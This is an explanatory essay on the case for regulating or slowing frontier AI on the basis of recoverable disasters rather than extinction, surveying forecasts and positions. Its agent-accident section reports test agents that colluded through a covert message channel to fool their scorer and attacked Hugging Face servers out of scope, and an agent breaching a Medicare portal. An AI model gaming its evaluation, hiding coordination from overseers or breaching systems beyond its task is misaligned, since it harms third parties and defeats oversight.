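# The case for regulating and slowing AI when extinction is judged unlikely

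## What the argument claims and who makes it

Since at least 2023, researchers, companies and governments have argued over whether to restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the dispute is about the risk of human extinction. People in the field half-jokingly call the chance that AI kills everyone "p(doom)", and their estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates ranging from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for work that underlies modern AI, puts the chance at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

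Another case for restraint does not rely on these numbers. Some people who consider extinction unlikely still want binding rules for the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some of them also want those models to improve more slowly. They worry about disasters that humanity would survive, such as a long collapse of the internet or an engineered epidemic.

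### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Some harms from AI are both large and moderately probable.
2. Binding rules, or a slowdown, would make those harms less likely or less severe.
3. AI companies will not do enough about them unprompted.
4. The harm avoided is worth more than the measures cost.
5. So governments should adopt binding rules, and perhaps bring about a slowdown as well.

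A large-scale harm here is an event or linked series of events that causes many deaths or at least about a billion dollars of damage, and from which humanity recovers. "Moderately probable" means a chance of roughly 1% to 50% over a decade, a working convention rather than a standard definition. The expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and premise 4 compares the reduction in expected loss with what is given up to achieve it.

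None of the four premises mentions extinction, and the definition of a large-scale harm excludes it, so a person who puts p(doom) at zero can accept them all. This distinguishes the argument from the more familiar claim that even a 1% chance of extinction is too much. That claim draws its force from the size of the loss, which makes almost any sacrifice to prevent it look small. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million.

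With a recoverable disaster, the expected loss limits how much prevention is worth. If a cyberattack that would do $300 billion of damage has a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss is $30 billion, and a measure aimed only at that harm cannot be worth more than this even if it works perfectly. A duty to report incidents might cost a small fraction of $30 billion, while a year's delay across a whole industry might cost many times that. Premise 4 therefore matters here, because a rule may satisfy it when a slowdown does not.

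If society can recover from a disaster, it can also wait for the harm and then repair it, an option that extinction rules out. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) favors this approach in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. He accepts that the risks exist but is optimistic that society can deal with them after the fact, because people have learned to live with and manage other people, "with all their distortions". Anyone who argues from lesser disasters therefore has to show that prevention is better than repair for at least some of them, which isn't necessary when arguing from extinction.

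### Four kinds of measure

People in this debate often use "regulation", "pause" and "slowdown" interchangeably, but how large the downsides are depends on which is meant. A binding rule is a legal duty backed by penalties, unlike a company's own promise. Many such rules would barely affect the speed of development. A deployment pause temporarily stops the release of models to users, though training may continue. A development pause temporarily stops the training of more capable models. A slowdown, or pacing, deliberately reduces how fast frontier models improve without stopping development.

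"Binding" describes a measure's legal force, and the other terms describe what happens to the models, so the categories can overlap. A law could impose a slowdown, or companies could agree to one without a law.

Proposed pauses vary in strength. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a "capability pause" in which one company stops its frontier training runs and, in some versions, its small-scale research on capabilities. He defends a conditional pause, in which the company moves staff to safety work and products but resumes training if its rivals do not pause too. An objection to an indefinite halt by one company does not necessarily apply to that proposal.

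Unlike the case for a reporting duty, the case for a slowdown also depends on someone using the extra time well and on rivals not simply using it to catch up.

### From the 2023 letter to September 2026

The first widely noticed proposal came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause, although more than 1,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*.

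Three years later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies made a weaker version of the call in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request was that the US government support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

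The signatories ask for tools to slow AI development, but they set no date or threshold for using them and no length of delay. That modest request may explain the breadth of the list, which includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement doesn't mention extinction, although some of the personal comments beneath it come close. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, signed the statement too. His signature shows that he wants the tools, but not how likely he thinks extinction is, and the same is true of most signatories.

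Extinction then took over the public discussion. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes the panic after millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate such odds.

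Amodei (2026) answered within days in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describing a smaller disaster. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that then do the same. The second was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Humanity would recover from this, but it would still be a large-scale harm by the definition above.

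Amodei's plan has three steps. First, Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to the company, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Pacing, he wrote, does not mean halting training or technical progress. He still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and so gave researchers little to study. He thinks an extra year or two would be useful now. Amodei does not himself consider catastrophe unlikely, since Axios reports that he puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, but the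 botnet case does not depend on that estimate.

According to the software developer Armin Ronacher in *P(doom)* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Musk both responded that they wanted to pace too. Demis Hassabis, who headed Google DeepMind, had taken a position before the essay. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Stephanie Chan of Google named him among the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. Describing his views in *Please Look Up* in July 2026, the commentator Saanya Ojha stresses that he was not calling for anyone to stop building AI. Supporting the ability to slow down does not amount to calling for a slowdown, and none of these endorsements commits a company to a particular delay.

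Asked about extinction on 10 September, President Donald Trump told reporters that he had no concerns and that he worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI". He put the US lead over China at about a year, Constantin reports. PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) reports that he met technology executives later that month and repeated that the country must not lose its lead. His lack of concern about extinction is compatible with every premise of the argument from lesser disasters, but the consequences of falling behind China bear directly on premise 4.

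### Low on extinction, in favour of restraint

The fullest first-hand version comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, emeritus professor at New York University and persistent critic of the AI industry's promises. In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, Marcus distinguished the chance of extinction from p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills 1% or more of the population. He wrote that extinction might be "vanishingly unlikely" but that catastrophe seemed much more likely. In one of his scenarios, criminals bet against the stock market and then shut down the American power grid and internet. The United States wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict escalates into war.

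Marcus's threshold of 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people, is very high. Covid-19, by his estimate, killed about one person in a thousand, and many large-scale harms would fall far below the threshold. He also gives no probability for catastrophe. He suggested 1% on Twitter in March 2023, but in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* he called that figure "just a thought experiment" and added only that the true number is not zero. A probability "a lot higher" than vanishingly unlikely could still be less than 1%, so his case supports the kind of risk described in premise 1 but does not establish its degree.

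Marcus has been more definite about policy. He signed the 2023 pause letter while doubting that superintelligence was near, then declined to sign a shorter statement about extinction. He told the news agency AFP, in the interview that Hürriyet Daily News carried, that the extinction scenarios were "not that concrete" but that he was troubled by companies building systems they could not control very well. His view of extinction has not changed since. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismissed extinction by 2030 and argued that a decade of doom talk had mainly made the AI companies richer and more powerful. By early October he was predicting that AI would lead to deaths and calling both self-regulation and the White House's safety framework insufficient, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns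 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. Those autumn interviews were about regulation, whereas his endorsement of a pause dates from 2023.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate and economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supports restraint for a different reason. In the exchange that Gans collected, Acemoglu suggests that AI laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, meaning brittle systems that malfunction more as people demand more of them. His remedy, in Gans's summary, is to limit how AI is used and keep it in safe domains. Gans objects that such limits would stop the experimentation through which people discover what AI is good for.

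Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also support the argument with a formal model, in which society does best to adopt a risky new technology gradually. Counterintuitively, if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical growth calls for slower adoption. Firms that do not bear all the damage they cause will not choose the best pace themselves, a version of premise 3, and a uniform rule for every sector helps but generally falls short of the optimum. The model concerns the spread of a technology through the economy, so its result does not automatically apply to slowing the training of frontier models. Acemoglu's only forecast of the size of AI's effects is about work. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that 10% job displacement within a decade is likely. He gives no comparable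 number for extinction in these statements.

Others share part of the position. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) expects that any AI strong enough to threaten humanity will be intelligent enough to value it. He offers little evidence for this hopeful assumption. He worries much more about people who use AI to hurt other people, and sees "tremendous value" in political solutions and cooperation within the industry. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Roger Myerson (2026), another Nobel laureate in economics, fears that AI could concentrate global power and undermine political institutions. He urges deliberate caution, especially in the countries that adopt AI first, but also looks for ways to raise safety standards without formal regulation. He might accept premise 1 but still want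 something other than a binding rule.

### The undecided and the opposed

Gowers belongs to neither side. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because, as he put it in October 2026, "I don't really know how much I ought to be worried". Until recently, he worried more about climate change than about AI. He is uncertain about extinction, and his eight-million-lives calculation is also an argument about extinction, so he can't be cited as a supporter of the case based on lesser disasters.

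Opponents of a slowdown often dispute the remedy rather than the danger. Ronacher shares Amodei's observations and most of his concerns, yet is "in strong opposition" to the essay. Ronacher worries mainly about what AI does to everyone outside the companies. The writer Michael Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, rejects both a slowdown and new AI-specific regulation. He argues that AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence, and that existing laws can handle the threats with some modification. He cites a post in which Trump promised to look for wrongdoing through the existing justice system, and he cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who reminded readers that AI has no exemption from current law. But Khan also wrote that new efforts can go ahead alongside enforcement, so it is doubtful that she shares Lind's opposition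 to new rules.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic path to extinction for at least three years. He wants the leading companies to keep their lead, because a company that is ahead has time to monitor its models and to delay when something looks risky. He argues that if only the leaders stopped, less careful companies would catch up. This is a serious objection to a halt by one company or a few, but a much weaker one to a rule that binds the whole industry. The AI firm Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.

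The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) makes a broader objection in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. Wolajacy argues that progress depends on sustained investment, that a pause would break this momentum, probably for a long time, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. Anyone who accepts this would not support a pause to prevent a harm such as a botnet. The argument about momentum is weaker against a slowdown in which training and investment continue.

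The view that only extinction could justify holding AI back is more often assumed than stated. Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student working on AI risk estimates, came close to stating it in an email that Marcus quoted in 2023. Englander wrote that people care about p(doom) because a higher figure makes them willing to accept larger sacrifices. Someone whose figure is very low, he wrote, might not want to restrict AI progress at all, "although you might want to regulate AI for other reasons". He thus separated regulating AI from slowing it, as does the argument, which concludes that AI should be regulated and "perhaps" slowed.

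In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, considers the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" beside those of doing too little. In a talk that Marcus quoted in 2023, she had put the overall probability of doom at 19%, while warning that she might change her mind the next day. The imbalance she describes is easy to accept if the probability is anywhere near that high. If the worst outcome is a disaster from which the world recovers, the losses from over-regulating and from doing too little are both finite, and whether one far outweighs the other depends on how likely and how large the harms are.

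## How likely and how large the harms are

The first premise of the argument requires harms that are both large and moderately probable, but forecasters give lower odds to bigger disasters. The odds in a forecast therefore depend partly on how bad an event must be to count. Some of the forecasts below include an accident that kills 50 people, while others include only the death of a tenth of humanity.

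### What sceptics expect short of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so on distant questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

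Participants estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and separately the chance that AI would reduce the population below 5,000, which counted as extinction. The table gives the median answers that Rose Hadshar reported together with the institute, and the answers on engineered pathogens from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

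| Forecasters | Cause and date | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AI, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 |
| Superforecasters | AI, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 24 |
| Superforecasters | AI, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 6 |
| The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' answers | AI, by 2100 | 1.82% | 0.088% | 21 |
| AI experts | AI, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 4 |
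| Superforecasters | Engineered pathogens, by 2100 | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
| Biorisk experts | Engineered pathogens, by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 3 |

The people who worry least about extinction have the widest gap between the two estimates, and their reasons help to explain it. Participants who doubted extinction argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down the millions of people who live in remote places. These arguments do not rule out mass deaths in cities.

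Still, the superforecasters' 0.73% by 2050 is less than 0.3% per decade, below the 1% threshold used here for a moderate probability, so the tournament alone does not establish premise 1. But that forecast covers only disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, and a disaster can be large-scale while killing far fewer.

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues followed up by bringing together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI to find the sources of the disagreement (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). After eight weeks of reading and debate, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The groups were much closer on a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance of extinction, a halving of the population,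 or a collapse in human well-being at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

The sceptics spread the 30% fairly evenly over the thousand years, which comes to about 0.3% per decade. The full figure is therefore a poor justification for rules in the 2020s, because most of the risk falls centuries from now. But they did not treat small probabilities as negligible. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

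The Forecasting Research Institute asks directly about lesser harms in a newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026, panelists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives median estimates of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters also gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, which implies a 31% to 35% chance of one by then.

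In 2022, superforecasters as a group put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2050 at 0.03%. In 2026, a different panel of superforecasters put the chance of a major harm event at 70%. Although the panels and years differ, the gap between these estimates is the best evidence that a person can dismiss extinction and still expect serious harm. The 2026 forecast strongly supports calling the harms "moderately probable", but it gives much less support to calling them "large", because the question does not separate an accident that kills 50 people, as a single train crash can, from $100 billion of damage.

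The same survey gives a rough sense of how much the pace of AI progress matters. The median expert puts the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5% if it matches or surpasses the best humans by then. Participants explained that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. A feasible slowdown might reduce the risk by less than this fivefold difference, since it might move the world only a small part of the way from the faster scenario to the slower one.

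The highest estimates come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and then revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. If organisations and governments continued their existing practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such an outcome within five years. With "pragmatic" precautions, they put only five risks above 10%, but still put all 24 above 5%.

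These numbers are hard to reconcile with the panel's. The panel's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance of any major AI harm event by 2031, even though 50 deaths were enough for an event to count as major. The Delphi experts gave 21% to weapons and cyberattacks alone over roughly the same period. Part of the difference arises because the Delphi study includes gradual and intangible harms. It also reports means, which a few high answers can pull up. The method may also have raised the figures, because experts had to spread their probability over five levels of severity, and people tend to assign some to every level. Otherwise it is hard to see why AI that performs unequally for different groups should have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with precautions. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, so the figures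 are more useful for ranking the harms than for measuring them.

### Large cyberattacks

AI makes it easier to find flaws in software and to write code that exploits them. If attackers exploit a flaw in a widely used system before its owners fix it, a single intrusion can cause outages across hospitals, banks or a power grid. Participants in the 2026 panel named cyberattacks, along with errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, as the most likely sources of a major harm event. The Delphi study's 21% estimate (confidence interval 15% to 27.5%) combines cyberattacks with biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons, so the share due to cyberattacks is unknown.

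Losses from ordinary cybercrime are easier to estimate because there is past data. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the figure for 2022. The panel's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. Respondents expected deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages to drive much of the increase. Cybercrime losses are the best-supported large number in the subject, but they come mostly from fraud against many separate victims. Although they total many billions of dollars, they may not count as a large-scale harm, because that requires one event or a linked series.

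The main counterargument is that AI will help defenders more than attackers. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a writer affiliated with OpenAI and Harvard, gives several reasons. Companies neglect security partly because programmers' time is expensive, and AI makes programming cheap. AI agents could also install updates and watch networks around the clock for hospitals and city halls that cannot afford security staff. In the longer run, AI could help prove mathematically that important programs are free of certain flaws.

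The argument is plausible for the long run. The essay concedes that attackers may adopt AI sooner, and the same hospitals and city halls are likely to be among the last to install the new defences. The danger would then be greatest in the next few years and decline afterwards.

### Accidents with autonomous agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with some access to computers or the internet. It can do damage without a human attacker if it pursues its task in a way nobody intended and the barriers around it fail, as happened on a large scale in July 2026.

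OpenAI was testing thousands of agents on hacking exercises, some of which it had unintentionally made impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents stuck on the impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages through a shared software store. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

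The agents were all trying to trick the automated scorer. They searched Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for clues to how the scorer worked, and eventually ran their own code on the company's servers. Roughly 700 agents took part. Over 90% of those active on the message board during the attack joined it quickly, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical. Some gave up their own chance of a good score to run experiments for the group, and together the agents reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

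This is unusually good evidence about behaviour. OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts and did not pay them. It could redact non-public information from their account, but they stated that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. But they spent only six days on site and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. They did not examine earlier incidents during training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

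In the other well-known case, a month earlier, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Neither breach caused close to a billion dollars of known damage. Both are evidence that agents get past their barriers, but we can't tell from them how often a breach would turn into a disaster.

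The 2030 essay gives a reason to expect that it rarely would. Its author thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cheat or break rules to complete a task but do not secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If so, companies can use one AI system to monitor another without much fear that the two will conspire. The July attack only partly fits this account. The agents were still trying to pass their tests, but hundreds of them, with different tasks, cooperated against the system that was meant to judge them. A separate monitor would not share their interest in fooling the scorer, so the attack weakens the case for AI monitoring but does not refute it.

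### Testing the botnet forecast

Amodei's botnet scenario is far worse than what happened in July, when he acknowledges the economic damage was minimal. He says agents might become capable of causing the larger disaster within 6 to 12 months, but he gives no probability that it will happen and does not explain how he arrived at his figure of hundreds of billions of dollars.

For the forecast to come true, agents would need the skill to hijack a large part of the internet, and a company's barriers would have to fail again. The botnet would also have to keep running after the company shut down the original agents, while defenders with their own AI tools tried to remove it. The July attack makes the first two steps believable. It counts against the third, because the attack faded on 12 and 13 July as the agents' scheduled runs ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and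 colleagues identified. The agents also found little at Hugging Face that helped them trick the scorer.

A single event that did $200 billion in damage would also be large by past standards, at nearly ten times the total cybercrime losses that the FBI reported for 2025. That total is not an upper limit, since it leaves out most of what a long internet outage would cost, but it suggests that hundreds of billions would be an extreme outcome.

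The 2026 panel's forecast is a rough check on the probability. The panel gave a one-in-four chance of a major harm event by 2031, or about 6% a year at most. That estimate covers AI events of every kind and uses a far lower threshold for deaths. The survey closed in June, before the attack, and some participants would presumably give a higher estimate now. A chance of a few percent for Amodei's botnet would still fit the panel's numbers, but he does not supply the evidence needed to support a much higher one. His forecast covers March to September 2027, so it has not yet been tested.

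### AI-assisted biological attack

An engineered epidemic could kill far more people than any of these accidents. The worry is that AI could give people with ordinary scientific training the knowledge and practical help that only specialists now have. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the danger from individuals and very small groups by combining six quantities:

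- how many people have the relevant education
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share the authorities would stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti estimates a baseline chance of 0.15% a year for such an epidemic. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers to plan, he estimates that the chance would rise to 1.0% a year and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven reviewers gave a lower median estimate of the chance with AI assistance, 0.6% a year.

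A larger survey supports the same conclusion. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Over a decade, those risks come to about 3% and 14%, which both count as moderate. Righetti worked on both studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

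Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers mean that the higher risk already applies.

The best evidence against that conclusion is a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The models came from about the same period as o3, so a high score on a written test evidently did not translate into much practical help for beginners. The 2030 essay likewise stresses that attackers need materials, manufacturing and distribution as well as information, though it treats biology as the field where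 information matters most.

The trial does not rule out the effect in Righetti's model. If the researchers divided the novices equally and about a tenth succeeded without AI, a gain of 10 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance in a group that small. The AI models tested are also more than a year old. The result is a good reason to prefer the lower estimates for 2025, but a weaker reason to prefer them for the AI models of late 2026.

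Experts also thought that precautions would reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Of all the harms considered here, this one has the most specific evidence that a rule could reduce it.

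### Severe job loss

AI could cause severe unemployment if firms replaced workers faster than the economy created other jobs for them. Inequality and unemployment is one of the five risks that the Delphi experts put above 10% even with precautions. One participant, quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, expected automation to eliminate some workers' jobs "while creating wealth for those who own and control AI systems".

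The likelihood again depends heavily on the threshold. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of annual world output, so a mild recession could qualify. Acemoglu's forecast of 10% job displacement within a decade, which would affect some 16 million jobs in the United States, better describes the size of the problem. Even that might never produce mass unemployment, because the displacement would be spread over ten years and many of the workers would find other jobs. Some of the lost wages would also go to consumers as lower prices or to businesses as higher profits, so society would lose less than the workers.

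Many economists doubt that AI will create a "permanent underclass", as the 2030 essay points out. Its author adds that a democracy would have to respond if most voters were suffering. It probably would eventually, but the response could be slow or poor. Severe job loss is likely enough to take seriously, but nobody has estimated its probability with much care.

### Manipulation and concentration of power

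The evidence on political persuasion is better than on almost any other harm here, because researchers can run experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the fear that a chatbot could quietly steer millions of users. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

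Hidden manipulation looks like a weak threat for now, although a one-point effect could decide a close election if it carried over to votes. Open persuasion is powerful, but opponents can see it and reply with AI of their own. Neither experiment measured the result of an election, where voters hear from several sides at once.

Power could also become concentrated without anyone changing their mind. A government that wants to pursue its opponents needs officials to cooperate, and officials sometimes leak, resign or refuse. The 2030 essay warns that AI systems might do none of these, and that legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check. A few people with sole access to the best models could gain a similar advantage.

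The Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from the centralisation of power at 18% within five years. The 2026 panel forecast a more concrete measure, the number of the world's ten largest economies that an established index classifies as authoritarian. China and Russia are the only two now, and the median forecast for 2040 is about the same. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight will join them. Democracies can fail for many reasons, so only part of that 25% is due to AI.

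A regime that uses AI to make itself permanent may leave a country no chance to recover, so this harm is hard to include in an argument about recoverable disasters. The Delphi study's severity scale put "authoritarian lock-in" on the same level as a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues concede that it might belong closer to 100 million.

### Where the estimates fail

No AI accident has yet killed thousands of people, so forecasters must rely on analogy and judgement, whereas insurers can price car accidents using data from millions of them. Forecasters' record on similar questions isn't reassuring. Righetti notes that in a 2005 survey, experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years, yet bioterrorist attacks have remained very rare.

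By contrast, participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated how quickly language models would improve, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. For one test of general knowledge, the experts gave the actual result a 25% probability, and the superforecasters gave it 7.2%. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their records therefore do not establish whether the experts' 12% or the superforecasters' 2% is the better estimate of catastrophe by 2100.

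The Delphi risks are far from independent, so adding up the separate estimates would count some disasters more than once. An AI-designed virus could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", and competition between companies makes several other risks worse. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't apply to risks that are linked in these ways.

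Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how people are asked to express them. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a survey in which members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in …") than in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could move an estimate from moderate to negligible. The effect probably matters less for a 62% forecast than for a 0.3% one, which is a reason to put more trust in the estimates of lesser harms.

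Vivid stories can also distort risk estimates. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An analyst who looks only at the past ignores the last two groups and underestimates the risk. A detailed scenario can lead to an overestimate, because each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true in full.

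Their remedy is to have one group write scenarios and an independent group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do something like the second part for terrorism, by estimating their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. In the simplest version of the model, total losses over a period are

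X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of disasters by time t and each Z is the cost of one of them. If disasters happen at an average rate of λ per year, the expected total is λ × t × the average cost. A good story is informative about Z, the cost, but it tends to raise people's guesses about λ too. Amodei's botnet has a story and a cost, and still lacks a λ.

The table collects the main estimates. The ratings of the evidence are judgements about how well it supports a large-scale harm in particular.

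| Harm | Estimated probability and size | Time span | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any major AI harm event | 62% (experts) to 70% (superforecasters) for 50 deaths or $100 billion | By 2050; about 31–35% by 2035 | Fair: large panel, but a low threshold for deaths |
| Large cyberattack | 21% for a catastrophic outcome, combined with other weapons | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Weak: overlapping categories |
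| Cybercrime | $46–70 billion of reported US losses a year | 2031 | Fair, but mostly many separate crimes |
| Agent accidents | No separate probability; minor damage so far | June and July 2026 | Good that breaches happen; weak on disasters |
| Botnet takeover | No probability given; hundreds of billions of dollars | March to September 2027 | Weak: one person's scenario |
| Biological attack | 0.3–1.5% a year for over 100,000 deaths | Forecast for 2028 | Fair: detailed surveys, but a laboratory trial found no significant help from AI |
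| Severe job loss | Over 10% for a catastrophic outcome; 10% of jobs displaced | Five years; a decade | Weak: low threshold, little modelling |
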